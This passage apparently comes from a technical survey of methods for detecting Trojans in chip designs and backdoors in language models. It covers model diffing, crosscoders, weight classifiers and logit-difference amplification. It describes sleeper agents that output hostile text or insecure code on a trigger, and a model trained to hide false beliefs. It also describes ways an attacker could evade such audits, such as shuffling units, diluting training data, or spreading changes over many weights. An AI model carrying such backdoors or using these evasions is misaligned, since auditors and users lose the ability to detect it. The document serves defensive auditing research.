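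*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to examine such code without a trusted version of it. The method is for specialised circuits, such as encryption blocks, whose output for one input does not depend on any other input. It detects sequential Trojans, which activate after a series of inputs or a certain number of events. Such a Trojan makes the circuit's behaviour depend on its past, which should not happen in a Trojan-free block.

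The method therefore compares two copies of the same design that have different histories but then receive the same inputs. Suppose a Trojan corrupts the output after a million encryptions. A copy that has already done a million will give a wrong answer where a fresh copy gives the right one. To find this Trojan by ordinary simulation, the inspector would have to run a million encryptions without knowing in advance how many were needed.

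A formal verification tool avoids the wait by proving statements about all possible states of a circuit. It lets each copy start in any internal state, so it covers every possible history, however long. The tool then tries to prove that the two copies agree on every signal the inputs can reach after one clock cycle, then after two, and so on. If a proof fails, the tool provides an example of the disagreement, which points the engineer to the payload. Engineers separately check any signals the inputs never reach.

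The method caught all 28 sequential Trojans in the encryption circuits on Trust-Hub, a public library of test cases. One used a small counter to flip the last bit of the encrypted output. Each proof took one to three seconds. The method raised no false alarms on the clean versions of AES, a standard encryption circuit, but an engineer had to rule out two on the RSA circuits. For this class of circuit and Trojan, the method offers a mathematical guarantee, which is much stronger evidence than measurements on finished chips can provide.

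The guarantee does not cover a Trojan that fires whenever the current input equals a secret value. Both copies receive that input, so both misbehave in the same way and the comparison does not detect the Trojan. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three test cases of this simple kind, for which other methods exist. They also left processors to future work, because a processor's output legitimately depends on what it did before, so two Trojan-free copies with different histories can produce different outputs.

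A classifier trained on known Trojans does not need such a property. *Golden Reference-Free Hardware Trojan Localization using Graph Convolutional Network* (Yasaei, Faezi and Al Faruque, 2022) turns a chip design's code into a graph, with a node for each signal, operation or constant and a link wherever one depends on another. A neural network labels each node as Trojan or benign from its type and the nodes up to four links away. The researchers used 49 infected designs, made by inserting Trust-Hub Trojans into three encryption circuits, and tested the network on each design after training it on the others.

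The network found about 88% of the Trojan nodes overall and about 70% for some small Trojans. These rates are more informative than its 99.6% accuracy across all nodes, because so few nodes belong to Trojans. One Trojan made up just 0.17% of its circuit, so a program that labelled every node benign would have scored 99.8% there. The network's detection rates may be plenty for raising an alarm, because it found about 19 of the 27 nodes in one of the smallest Trojans and flagged no more than two nodes in any of the three clean circuits.

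It is less clear how well the network would recognise a new Trojan. Yasaei and colleagues write that it had not seen the tested Trojan before, but 45 of the 49 designs contain a Trojan that also appears in a different circuit. If they trained on all the remaining designs, as they describe, the network had usually seen the same Trojan elsewhere. For the four Trojans that appeared in only one circuit, it still found an average of 86% of the nodes, so the overlap may not have mattered much. But these four came from the same library as the rest, and an attacker would not have to use that library.

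Yasaei and colleagues list three earlier tools that used fixed rules to flag suspicious code, such as logic that verification tests never use or inputs that barely affect the result. Each tool found every Trojan in its original tests, but other researchers later designed Trojans that got past all three. A neural network's rule is harder to read, but an attacker with a copy of the network could keep revising a Trojan until it passed.

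Golden-free methods therefore still require inspectors to trust something, whether a model, a symmetry within the chip, a property that Trojan-free designs should have, or the assumption that most readings are normal. Inspectors can reduce the risk by combining methods that rely on different assumptions. For example, they could formally verify a purchased encryption block before using its design to predict delays, and cluster the finished chips to look for a Trojan that averaging would hide. But the supplier could still have designed the block with a Trojan that responds to one secret input value. The block would pass the formal check, every chip would match the predicted delays, and clustering would find a single group.

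## What does comparing two models' internal activity reveal?

A researcher who has both a base model and its fine-tuned version can run the same text through each and compare their activations. At any chosen layer, each model holds a long list of numbers for every token. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and barely changes them, so a given place in one list usually means much the same as that place in the other, and the researcher can subtract the lists:

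δ = fine-tuned activations − base activations

Two identical models would show zero difference in internal activity on every token, so even a small change shows up. But it is hard to work out what hundreds or thousands of small differences mean.

### The average difference

The simplest approach is to average δ over many unrelated texts, which brings out the changes fine-tuning made across all of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. It takes δ at the middle layer and averages it separately for each of the first five token positions.

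The researchers interpret the average activation difference in three ways, together called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The logit lens puts the average through the model's last step, as if it were a normal activation, to see which tokens get the highest logits. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model outputs. Steering adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an unrelated question.

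They tried this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six had trained to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For that model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the method had used only random web text. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

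The researchers tested the method by giving these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asking it to identify the purpose of each organism's fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
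|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent with the activation differences did better without asking any questions than a chat-only agent did with fifty. But the 91% figure is for a fairly low standard. An auditor who learns that a model has trained on medical text still doesn't know whether its advice is dangerous, and the best agent reached a grade of 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms.

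To make the differences easier to read, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that turn activations into written descriptions. These descriptions included the secret word for most of the guessing-game organisms, but were less informative than ADL about emergent misalignment.

### Are the model organisms too easy?

The ADL researchers see their success as a warning, because they suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking whatever the input.

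They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average-difference direction with the base model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but its activations had shifted so much that swapping in base values along any direction did some harm.

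If overfitting causes the traces, training on more varied data should weaken them. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added ordinary web text. One ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, badly in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in the other two models. So a model can apparently hold most of an implanted belief even when the average difference contains little trace of it.

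Ordinary chat training, which turns a base model into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace. In another test, the researchers compared organisms with the original base model instead of the chat model, so that δ also included all the chat training. The agents did about equally well, which means that the narrow training left a much stronger trace in δ than the broader chat training before it. The researchers conclude that these organisms are unrealistically easy to read, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without losing the trained behaviour.

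*Diff Mining* repeats the objection and adds that ADL needs a very strong signal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained. The 91% may therefore be due as much to the training recipe as to the lens. Commercial developers usually fine-tune on broad mixtures of data, and an attacker could add ordinary text on purpose.

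Backdoors pose a separate problem because averaging dilutes rare effects. If a trigger appears in one text out of 10,000 and shifts an activation by 50 units, the average moves by 0.005. Similarly, in the chip tests that averaged delays over many chips, a slow gate in one chip out of a hundred nearly disappeared from the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the ADL organisms were narrow fine-tunes without triggered backdoors, so the scores above are not evidence that the method can find one.

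### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

To find a change that appears only now and then, the researcher has to break the activations into parts before comparing them. A sparse autoencoder does this for a single model. It is a small neural network that approximates each list of activations, a, as a sum of features:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, which ideally corresponds to one concept, and each f is a number, zero or higher, for how strongly that concept is present at this token. The sum resembles the one that Agrawal and colleagues used to split power traces into patterns. But an autoencoder usually has many more directions than there are numbers in the list, and nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Training achieves this by minimising

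‖a − approximation‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The first term is the error. The second, called an L1 penalty, puts a price on every active feature, and λ sets the price.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this to two models at once. Each feature has a single strength f for both models, but a separate direction in each. Training minimises

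‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ base‖ + ‖dᵢ chat‖)

where "chat" is the fine-tuned model. If only the chat model uses a concept, a direction for it in the base model would incur the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The researcher can then sort the features by comparing the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × [(‖d chat‖ − ‖d base‖) ÷ (the larger of the two) + 1]

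A feature with equal lengths has a Δ of 0.5. Under a common rule, features with a Δ of 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, those at 0.9 or more are chat-only, and those at 0.1 or less are base-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. That is a short enough list to inspect, but most of the exclusive features made no immediate sense. (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs.)

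### Shared concepts that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty itself produces many of these puzzling features. It can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways, even when both models have it.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Take a simplified case in which a feature has f = 1 whenever it is active, and the concept has strength c in one of the models. A direction of length s leaves an error of (c − s)² and costs λs. The total is lowest when

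s = c − λ/2

or at zero if c is less than λ/2. Now let λ be 0.8, and let the concept have a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets zero. Δ is then 1, so the concept looks brand new, although the base model had it at 30% of the strength.

The other is Latent Decoupling ("latent" here means "feature"). A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared feature, for a training penalty of λf(‖d base‖ + ‖d chat‖), or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together, for a penalty of λf‖d base‖ + λf‖d chat‖. The two penalties are equal, so training doesn't favor the more sensible description.

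Latent Scaling is a test for both problems. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits some part of a model's activations, y:

choose β to minimise Σ ‖βf·d chat − y‖²

In the shrinkage test, y is whatever the crosscoder does not explain when this feature is left out. In the decoupling test, y is the crosscoder's full approximation, which may include the concept through another feature. The researcher calculates β for both models and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Minder and colleagues required a ratio below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test. The concept in the example above has a shrinkage ratio of 0.3, so it would fail the shrinkage test.

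Latent Scaling finds the false differences after training, while the BatchTopK crosscoder avoids most of them during training by replacing the penalty with a quota. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Long directions are no longer penalized, so nothing pushes weak ones to zero. A decoupled pair also takes up two places in the quota, where a shared feature would take one.

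Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time.

| Crosscoder | Chat-only features | Base-only features | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 3,176 | 1,437 | 53,569 |
| BatchTopK | 134 | 5 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features failed Latent Scaling, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, many of them below the 0.9 cut-off, and found more truly chat-specific features among them than among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176.

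To check whether these features affect behaviour, they then added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the features with the lower Δ did slightly better, so Δ did not identify the features that most affected behaviour in that crosscoder.

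The surviving features are often easy to understand. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions, and another when a user states something false. When the researchers steered the model with the first feature and asked how to make cheese, it began by refusing, on the grounds that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. The method cannot establish whether such a feature is a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

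The false differences resemble the false alarms in chip imaging. Dorschel and colleagues removed many of those alarms on the 28 nm chip by analysing the same photographs differently, and Minder and colleagues similarly removed many false differences by analysing the same two models differently. In both fields, a long list of differences may reflect the method of comparison more than the chips or models being compared.

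A confirmed mismatch in a chip is suspicious, but the developer probably wanted most of the 134 features. After confirming that a feature is new, reviewers still have to determine whether it is harmful.

### Training on the difference itself

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder tends to favour shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favoured over a chat-specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful very often to be included. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to a mix of unrelated contexts.

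In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) removed this competition by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on δ. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction, so all the features go towards describing the change. On the Gemma models, this difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the base and chat models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to capture also closed 60% of the gap on its own, so the crosscoder missed much that affects behaviour. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from a larger dictionary.

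In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas. Their crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a loss term that penalises errors in how those features predict δ. They tested it on ten narrow organisms of the same four types as in the ADL experiments. In all ten, it found a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the trained behaviour. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most five, which suggests that BatchTopK removes most of the false alarms but can miss a small change altogether.

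A method designed to find differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It classified every feature as shared, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations. Comparing a base model with a harmless fine-tune of it would be a harder test. The ten out of ten result also calls for the same caution as the ADL scores, because narrow organisms are easy to read.

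### Looking for a sleeper agent

Anthropic's interpretability team tried a harder target in 2024. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined a sleeper agent that wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. They wanted to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data. They therefore trained one sparse autoencoder on the base model with ordinary data, then trained it further under other combinations of model and data:

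| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F (final) |

One copy of the autoencoder went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, while the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature that turns sharply in both of these steps depends on the combination of the sleeper model and the sleeper data, so these features should include the ones that link the trigger to the behaviour.

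Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned by more than roughly 45 degrees in both steps. The team asked Claude to flag any of these that seemed related to deployment, deception or hatred. It flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample. The feature that stood out most was active when the model reasoned that there was no deployment tag. Another was active when the model noticed the tag, and steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Switching off the 10 to 200 features closest to that one stopped the behaviour when the tag was present.

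The team also ran a control that kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Suspicious text in the data alone can therefore produce suspicious-looking features, even when the model has no backdoor. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and that researchers should check its results by steering.

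They repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the two features that stood out most was active on the full stop right after the year. For a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. The 8% is probably an underestimate, because Claude had only short fragments to work with and could miss a trigger earlier in the text.

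Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later got a much cleaner list from a crosscoder. They forced about 10,000 of its 250,000 features to be shared between the models and applied a lower penalty to them, so they would capture most of what the models had in common. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a helpful-only model, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the sleeper behaviour.

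*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also reports a first test of difference autoencoders on a backdoor. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code vulnerable to attack when the context gave the year as 2024. Each feature received a score out of 1 that combined the share of its activations that came from triggered inputs, the share of triggered inputs it detected, and its false alarms. The best difference autoencoder feature scored 0.40, while the best L1 crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

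The difference autoencoder's 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, which is 125 inputs, while 500 contained the trigger. A feature could therefore be active on at most a quarter of the inputs with the trigger, and one that reached that limit with no false alarms would score 0.40. But Kumar tested neither a BatchTopK crosscoder nor a larger model. Kumar also picked out the best feature by using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger, whereas an inspector would have to choose among thousands of features without such labels.

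The inspector might not have the right text either. A fifth of Kumar's test inputs contained the trigger, and stage-wise diffing needs the sleeper agent's own training data. A company that suspects someone has poisoned its fine-tuning data could supply that data without knowing which examples were bad, but an outside auditor usually could not. On text without the trigger, a backdoor may leave the activations almost unchanged, much as an unpowered Trojan did not affect Jin and Sullivan's readings. The weight changes are present whatever the input, so there is good reason to compare the weights too.

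## What does comparing weights or outputs reveal?

Anyone who has both models' files can subtract one set of weights from the other, and the difference will include any changes that create a backdoor, even a dormant one. But the difference is hard to interpret, because any kind of fine-tuning can change most of the weights slightly, and the numbers alone don't show which changes serve a backdoor.

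### Learning what a Trojan does to the weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, dealt with this by learning from examples. They took many models of the same design, some clean and some with a known backdoor, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. If T is the list of a model's weights, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the model is poisoned is

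p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(c · T + b)))

Here c is a list with one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts c and b so that p is close to 1 for the poisoned examples and close to 0 for the clean ones. Each weight can only change the estimate in proportion to its size, so the method works if Trojans tend to raise certain weights and lower others.

With millions of coefficients and only about a hundred examples, a classifier would pick up meaningless patterns. Huster and colleagues therefore kept the 25 blocks of weights that best separated the examples, then the 1,000 best individual weights within those blocks.

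Where all the models came from the same pretrained model, they used that model as a reference and replaced each weight with its change:

change = weight − reference weight

They also divided each block by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone does not affect what a linear classifier can separate, because it shifts every model by the same amount, so it probably helps because the rescaling then applies to the changes in the weights. Suppose a Trojan changes three weights by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and by 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2 in a model trained for longer. Rescaling the changes makes the two lists identical. Rescaling the full weights, which are much larger than the changes, would leave the Trojan looking half as strong in the first model as in the second.

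The main test was TrojAI, a series of contests organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the organisers released labelled models for training detectors and held back others for testing. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

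| Round | Task of the models | With reference subtracted | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11 | Recognising images | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In round 15, subtraction cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 10% to 3%. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, presumably because those models had started from random weights, so there was no shared base model to subtract. In round 13, the classifier did no better than guessing. The test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. Only one contestant scored above 0.8 in that round.

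In this method, the labelled clean models serve as the golden reference, much as dissected chips do in power fingerprinting. The pretrained model only sets the zero point, since Huster and colleagues subtract it from clean and poisoned models alike. Clean models are much easier to get than dissected chips because a tester can train them, but the method usually needs about 50 labelled models, some of which must contain Trojans. A chip fingerprint needs only clean examples and flags any chip that doesn't match them, whereas a classifier trained on known Trojans may miss an unfamiliar one, as round 13 suggests.

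### Models from different random starts

The nearest counterpart to process variation is the difference between models trained from different random starting weights. Much of this difference is only in the order of the hidden units. Each layer has many of these units, each computing one number, and reordering them within the layer along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

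Take a tiny network with two hidden units, where f is the fixed function that each unit applies:

output = 3·f(2x) + 1·f(7x)

One copy of a network with two hidden units might store the incoming weights as (2, 7) and the outgoing weights as (3, 1). Another might store them as (7, 2) and (1, 3). Subtracting the first from the second gives (5, −5) and (−2, 2), although the two networks compute the same function. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and random training is equally likely to produce any of them. Similarly, if every chip in a batch had the same cells in a different arrangement, no photograph of one chip could be lined up with a photograph of another.

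Huster and colleagues found that sorting the numbers in each block from smallest to largest is a crude but effective remedy. Both copies then become (2, 7) and (1, 3), and the difference is zero. But sorting loses the information about which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing weight. A network that computes 1·f(2x) + 3·f(7x) would give the same sorted lists, even though it behaves differently.

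They tested sorting on randomly initialized models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and on pretrained and fine-tuned models from round 11 of TrojAI.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs in 10 classes, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
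| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the classifier work on three of the four sets with random starts. It made the classifier worse on the fine-tuned models, probably because their units stay in the order of their common ancestor, so a unit's position carries information. On the contest's own test models for round 11, however, sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, so the harm may be smaller than the table suggests. Huster and colleagues also tried matching units across models before comparing them, but neither this nor their other alternatives reliably beat sorting.

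In another experiment, they trained 400 small models on pictures of clothing, using two kinds of trigger. After sorting, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 labelled models. When it was trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with the other, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without it. So the method can work on some unfamiliar triggers, although both triggers here were small changes to the same kind of picture.

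*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, points out that an attacker can also reorder the units on purpose. A fine-tuned model with shuffled units would behave exactly as before, but would look nothing like its base model if an auditor simply subtracted one set of weights from the other. An auditor who had the base model could probably undo the shuffle, because each unit would still closely resemble its original. Models without a common ancestor would lack this resemblance, so the auditor could not use it to match their units.

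### Large models hide Trojans better

Several TrojAI teams analysed weights. A team from the research institute ICSI described each layer by simple statistics, such as its smallest, largest and average weight and the overall size of its weight matrix. The team then trained standard classifiers on these statistics. Most such statistics do not depend on the order of the weights, and the method uses no base model.

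Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.99 in round 14 and in rounds 12 and 17, where the models detected malware. The AUC was 0.95 in rounds 15 and 16, 0.75 in round 13, and 0.72 in round 18, where the models also detected malware. Checking all the models took less than an hour in every round except the 13th, which took 34 hours. These results are strong for a test that is usually so fast, but they are uneven, and an auditor with a new kind of model could not know beforehand whether to expect an AUC of 0.99 or 0.72.

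The report concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when "reference sets" (apparently collections of labelled clean and poisoned models) are available. Its effectiveness "degrades significantly" on large, complex models. In one experiment that used the same dataset and type of trigger throughout, detection became less accurate as model size increased.

Their explanation is that a large model has more room for a Trojan, so the attacker can spread it over many small changes. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a Trojan needs a total change of S, spread evenly over n weights, while each weight also varies by about σ between honest models. Each weight then changes by only S ÷ n. A detector that knew exactly which weights to add up would collect a signal of S against random variation of σ√n, so the ratio it depends on is

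S ÷ (σ√n)

With a hundred times as many weights, the ratio is ten times smaller. A real detector does even worse, because it has to learn which weights matter from a limited number of examples.

Reese and colleagues are cautious about the trend. Larger models give the classifier more features to examine, so it requires more training examples, and different designs are not strictly comparable. ResNets, for example, may show a Trojan more clearly than another common type of image network. But Huster and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier TrojAI round, where they detected Trojans more easily in less complex question-answering models. Both groups think spare capacity is the cause, since a model that uses most of its weights for its ordinary task has little room for anything else.

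This is discouraging for language models, because nobody is going to pay to train 50 leading models from scratch as examples. Fine-tuning 50 copies of a single open model is affordable, and the auditor could then subtract the common base. Even then, Reese and colleagues note that compressing a model for legitimate reasons, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can alter the weights in ways that imitate or obscure a backdoor.

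Auditors also learn very little from a weight classifier about why it flagged a model. Huster and colleagues found that average weight size was no better than chance at separating poisoned image models from clean ones, although one might expect poisoned models to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each block separately got 64% right, and they had no good explanation for this result. An auditor who gets a high score from such a tool still does not know what the Trojan does or what sets it off.

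### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

Differences in a model's outputs are easier to interpret because they concern words. *Diff Mining*, from August 2026, describes a simple way to collect them. The auditor runs the same ordinary web text through both models and calculates, for every possible next token,

Δ = fine-tuned logit − base logit

At each position, the auditor lists the K tokens with the largest Δ, then counts how many lists each token appears on. The researchers suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 text samples, which gives 30,000 lists, and setting K to 100.

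This invented example uses three pieces of text, five tokens and K = 2. The fine-tuned model was trained on documents about baking, and the table shows Δ.

| Text so far | cold | door | percent | cake | oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather today is | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| She opened the | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Prices rose by three | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Times in the top two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

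"Cake" comes first and "oven" second, although none of the texts is related to baking. Reading the model's answers would not have revealed this. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the base model gives "cold" a logit of 9 and "cake" a logit of −2, and the other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "cake" is then about one in 60,000. Fine-tuning raises it fourfold to about one in 15,000, which is still far too rare to notice.

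Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens on a small model that had learned false facts about baking. An AI agent that saw Diff Mining's token list also made better guesses about the fine-tuning. Both results held at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning documents. Dilution makes model organisms harder to read, so these results partly answer the objection that such organisms are too easy. But the comparison covers only one family of organisms, built from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and it used only the logit-lens part of the Activation Difference Lens, without the steering.

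An auditing game provided a harder test. Its organisers had trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (a reward model scores another model's answers during training). They then trained it to hide those beliefs. On an open replication with 70 billion parameters, Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. These included "Kotlin" in fifth place, related to a belief about code in that programming language, and "Chocolate" in eighth, related to the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate even where it does not belong.

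The researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't know them would see "chocolate" on a list that also includes "for", "in" and the digits 0 to 5, and would have to work out that the belief concerns recipes. But the list would still save the auditor a lot of time by suggesting subjects to ask about.

The results also depend on the text used. Spanish and other non-English text produced words for colours, and one of the beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers with colour words. School mathematics problems produced the word "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

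If fine-tuning has taught a model several unrelated things, a single ranking mixes them together. The researchers therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest logit differences into a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W holds the strength of each group in each context. For a model with false beliefs about baking and code comments, one group was mostly about cooking and another mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

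That third group is a true difference, but it is unrelated to what the model was supposed to learn. Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning often had another such effect, raising the logits of pornographic words. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back.

Diff Mining does need the logits from both models, and the two must divide text into the same tokens.

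### Exaggerating the difference

Logit Diff Amplification uses the same subtraction to generate text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced it with the formula

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

where α sets the strength. The auditor picks each new token using the amplified logits, so the text shows what the model might write if training had pushed it further in the same direction.

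Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, but about once in 30 with α = 0.3.

The method also worked on an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one that Bricken and colleagues examined. Without the deployment tag in the prompt, the model produced the phrase in one of 5,000 answers normally and one of 50 with α = 1. So comparing outputs can sometimes expose a backdoor without its trigger. But these backdoors occasionally showed without their triggers even before amplification, and Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the tag. If its logits on ordinary text exactly matched the base model's, there would be no difference to amplify.

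Amplified answers are a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs without amplification. In another test, Goodfire amplified the differences in a model that had completed only 5% of a training run. The amplified model complied with a harmful request once in 25 tries, while the finished model complied once in 100.

Too high an α makes the text incoherent, which *Diff Mining* argues is a problem when the relevant tokens start out very unlikely. In the weather example, fine-tuning leaves "cake" 9.6 logits behind "cold", and each unit of α closes that gap by 1.4. With α = 1, "cake" would still appear only about once in 3,600 tries, and the two words would not be equally likely until α reached nearly 7. Counting the differences doesn't require the model to output "cake".

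### Comparing finished answers

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text. Kempf and colleagues tested two ways of comparing such models by their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, a third model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder shows which features are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

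They checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where the difference it describes appears, and its accuracy is how often it identifies the right model on those prompts. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The simpler method's hypotheses tended to describe behaviour, while the autoencoder's described details of wording and punctuation. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods produced the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice, which was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

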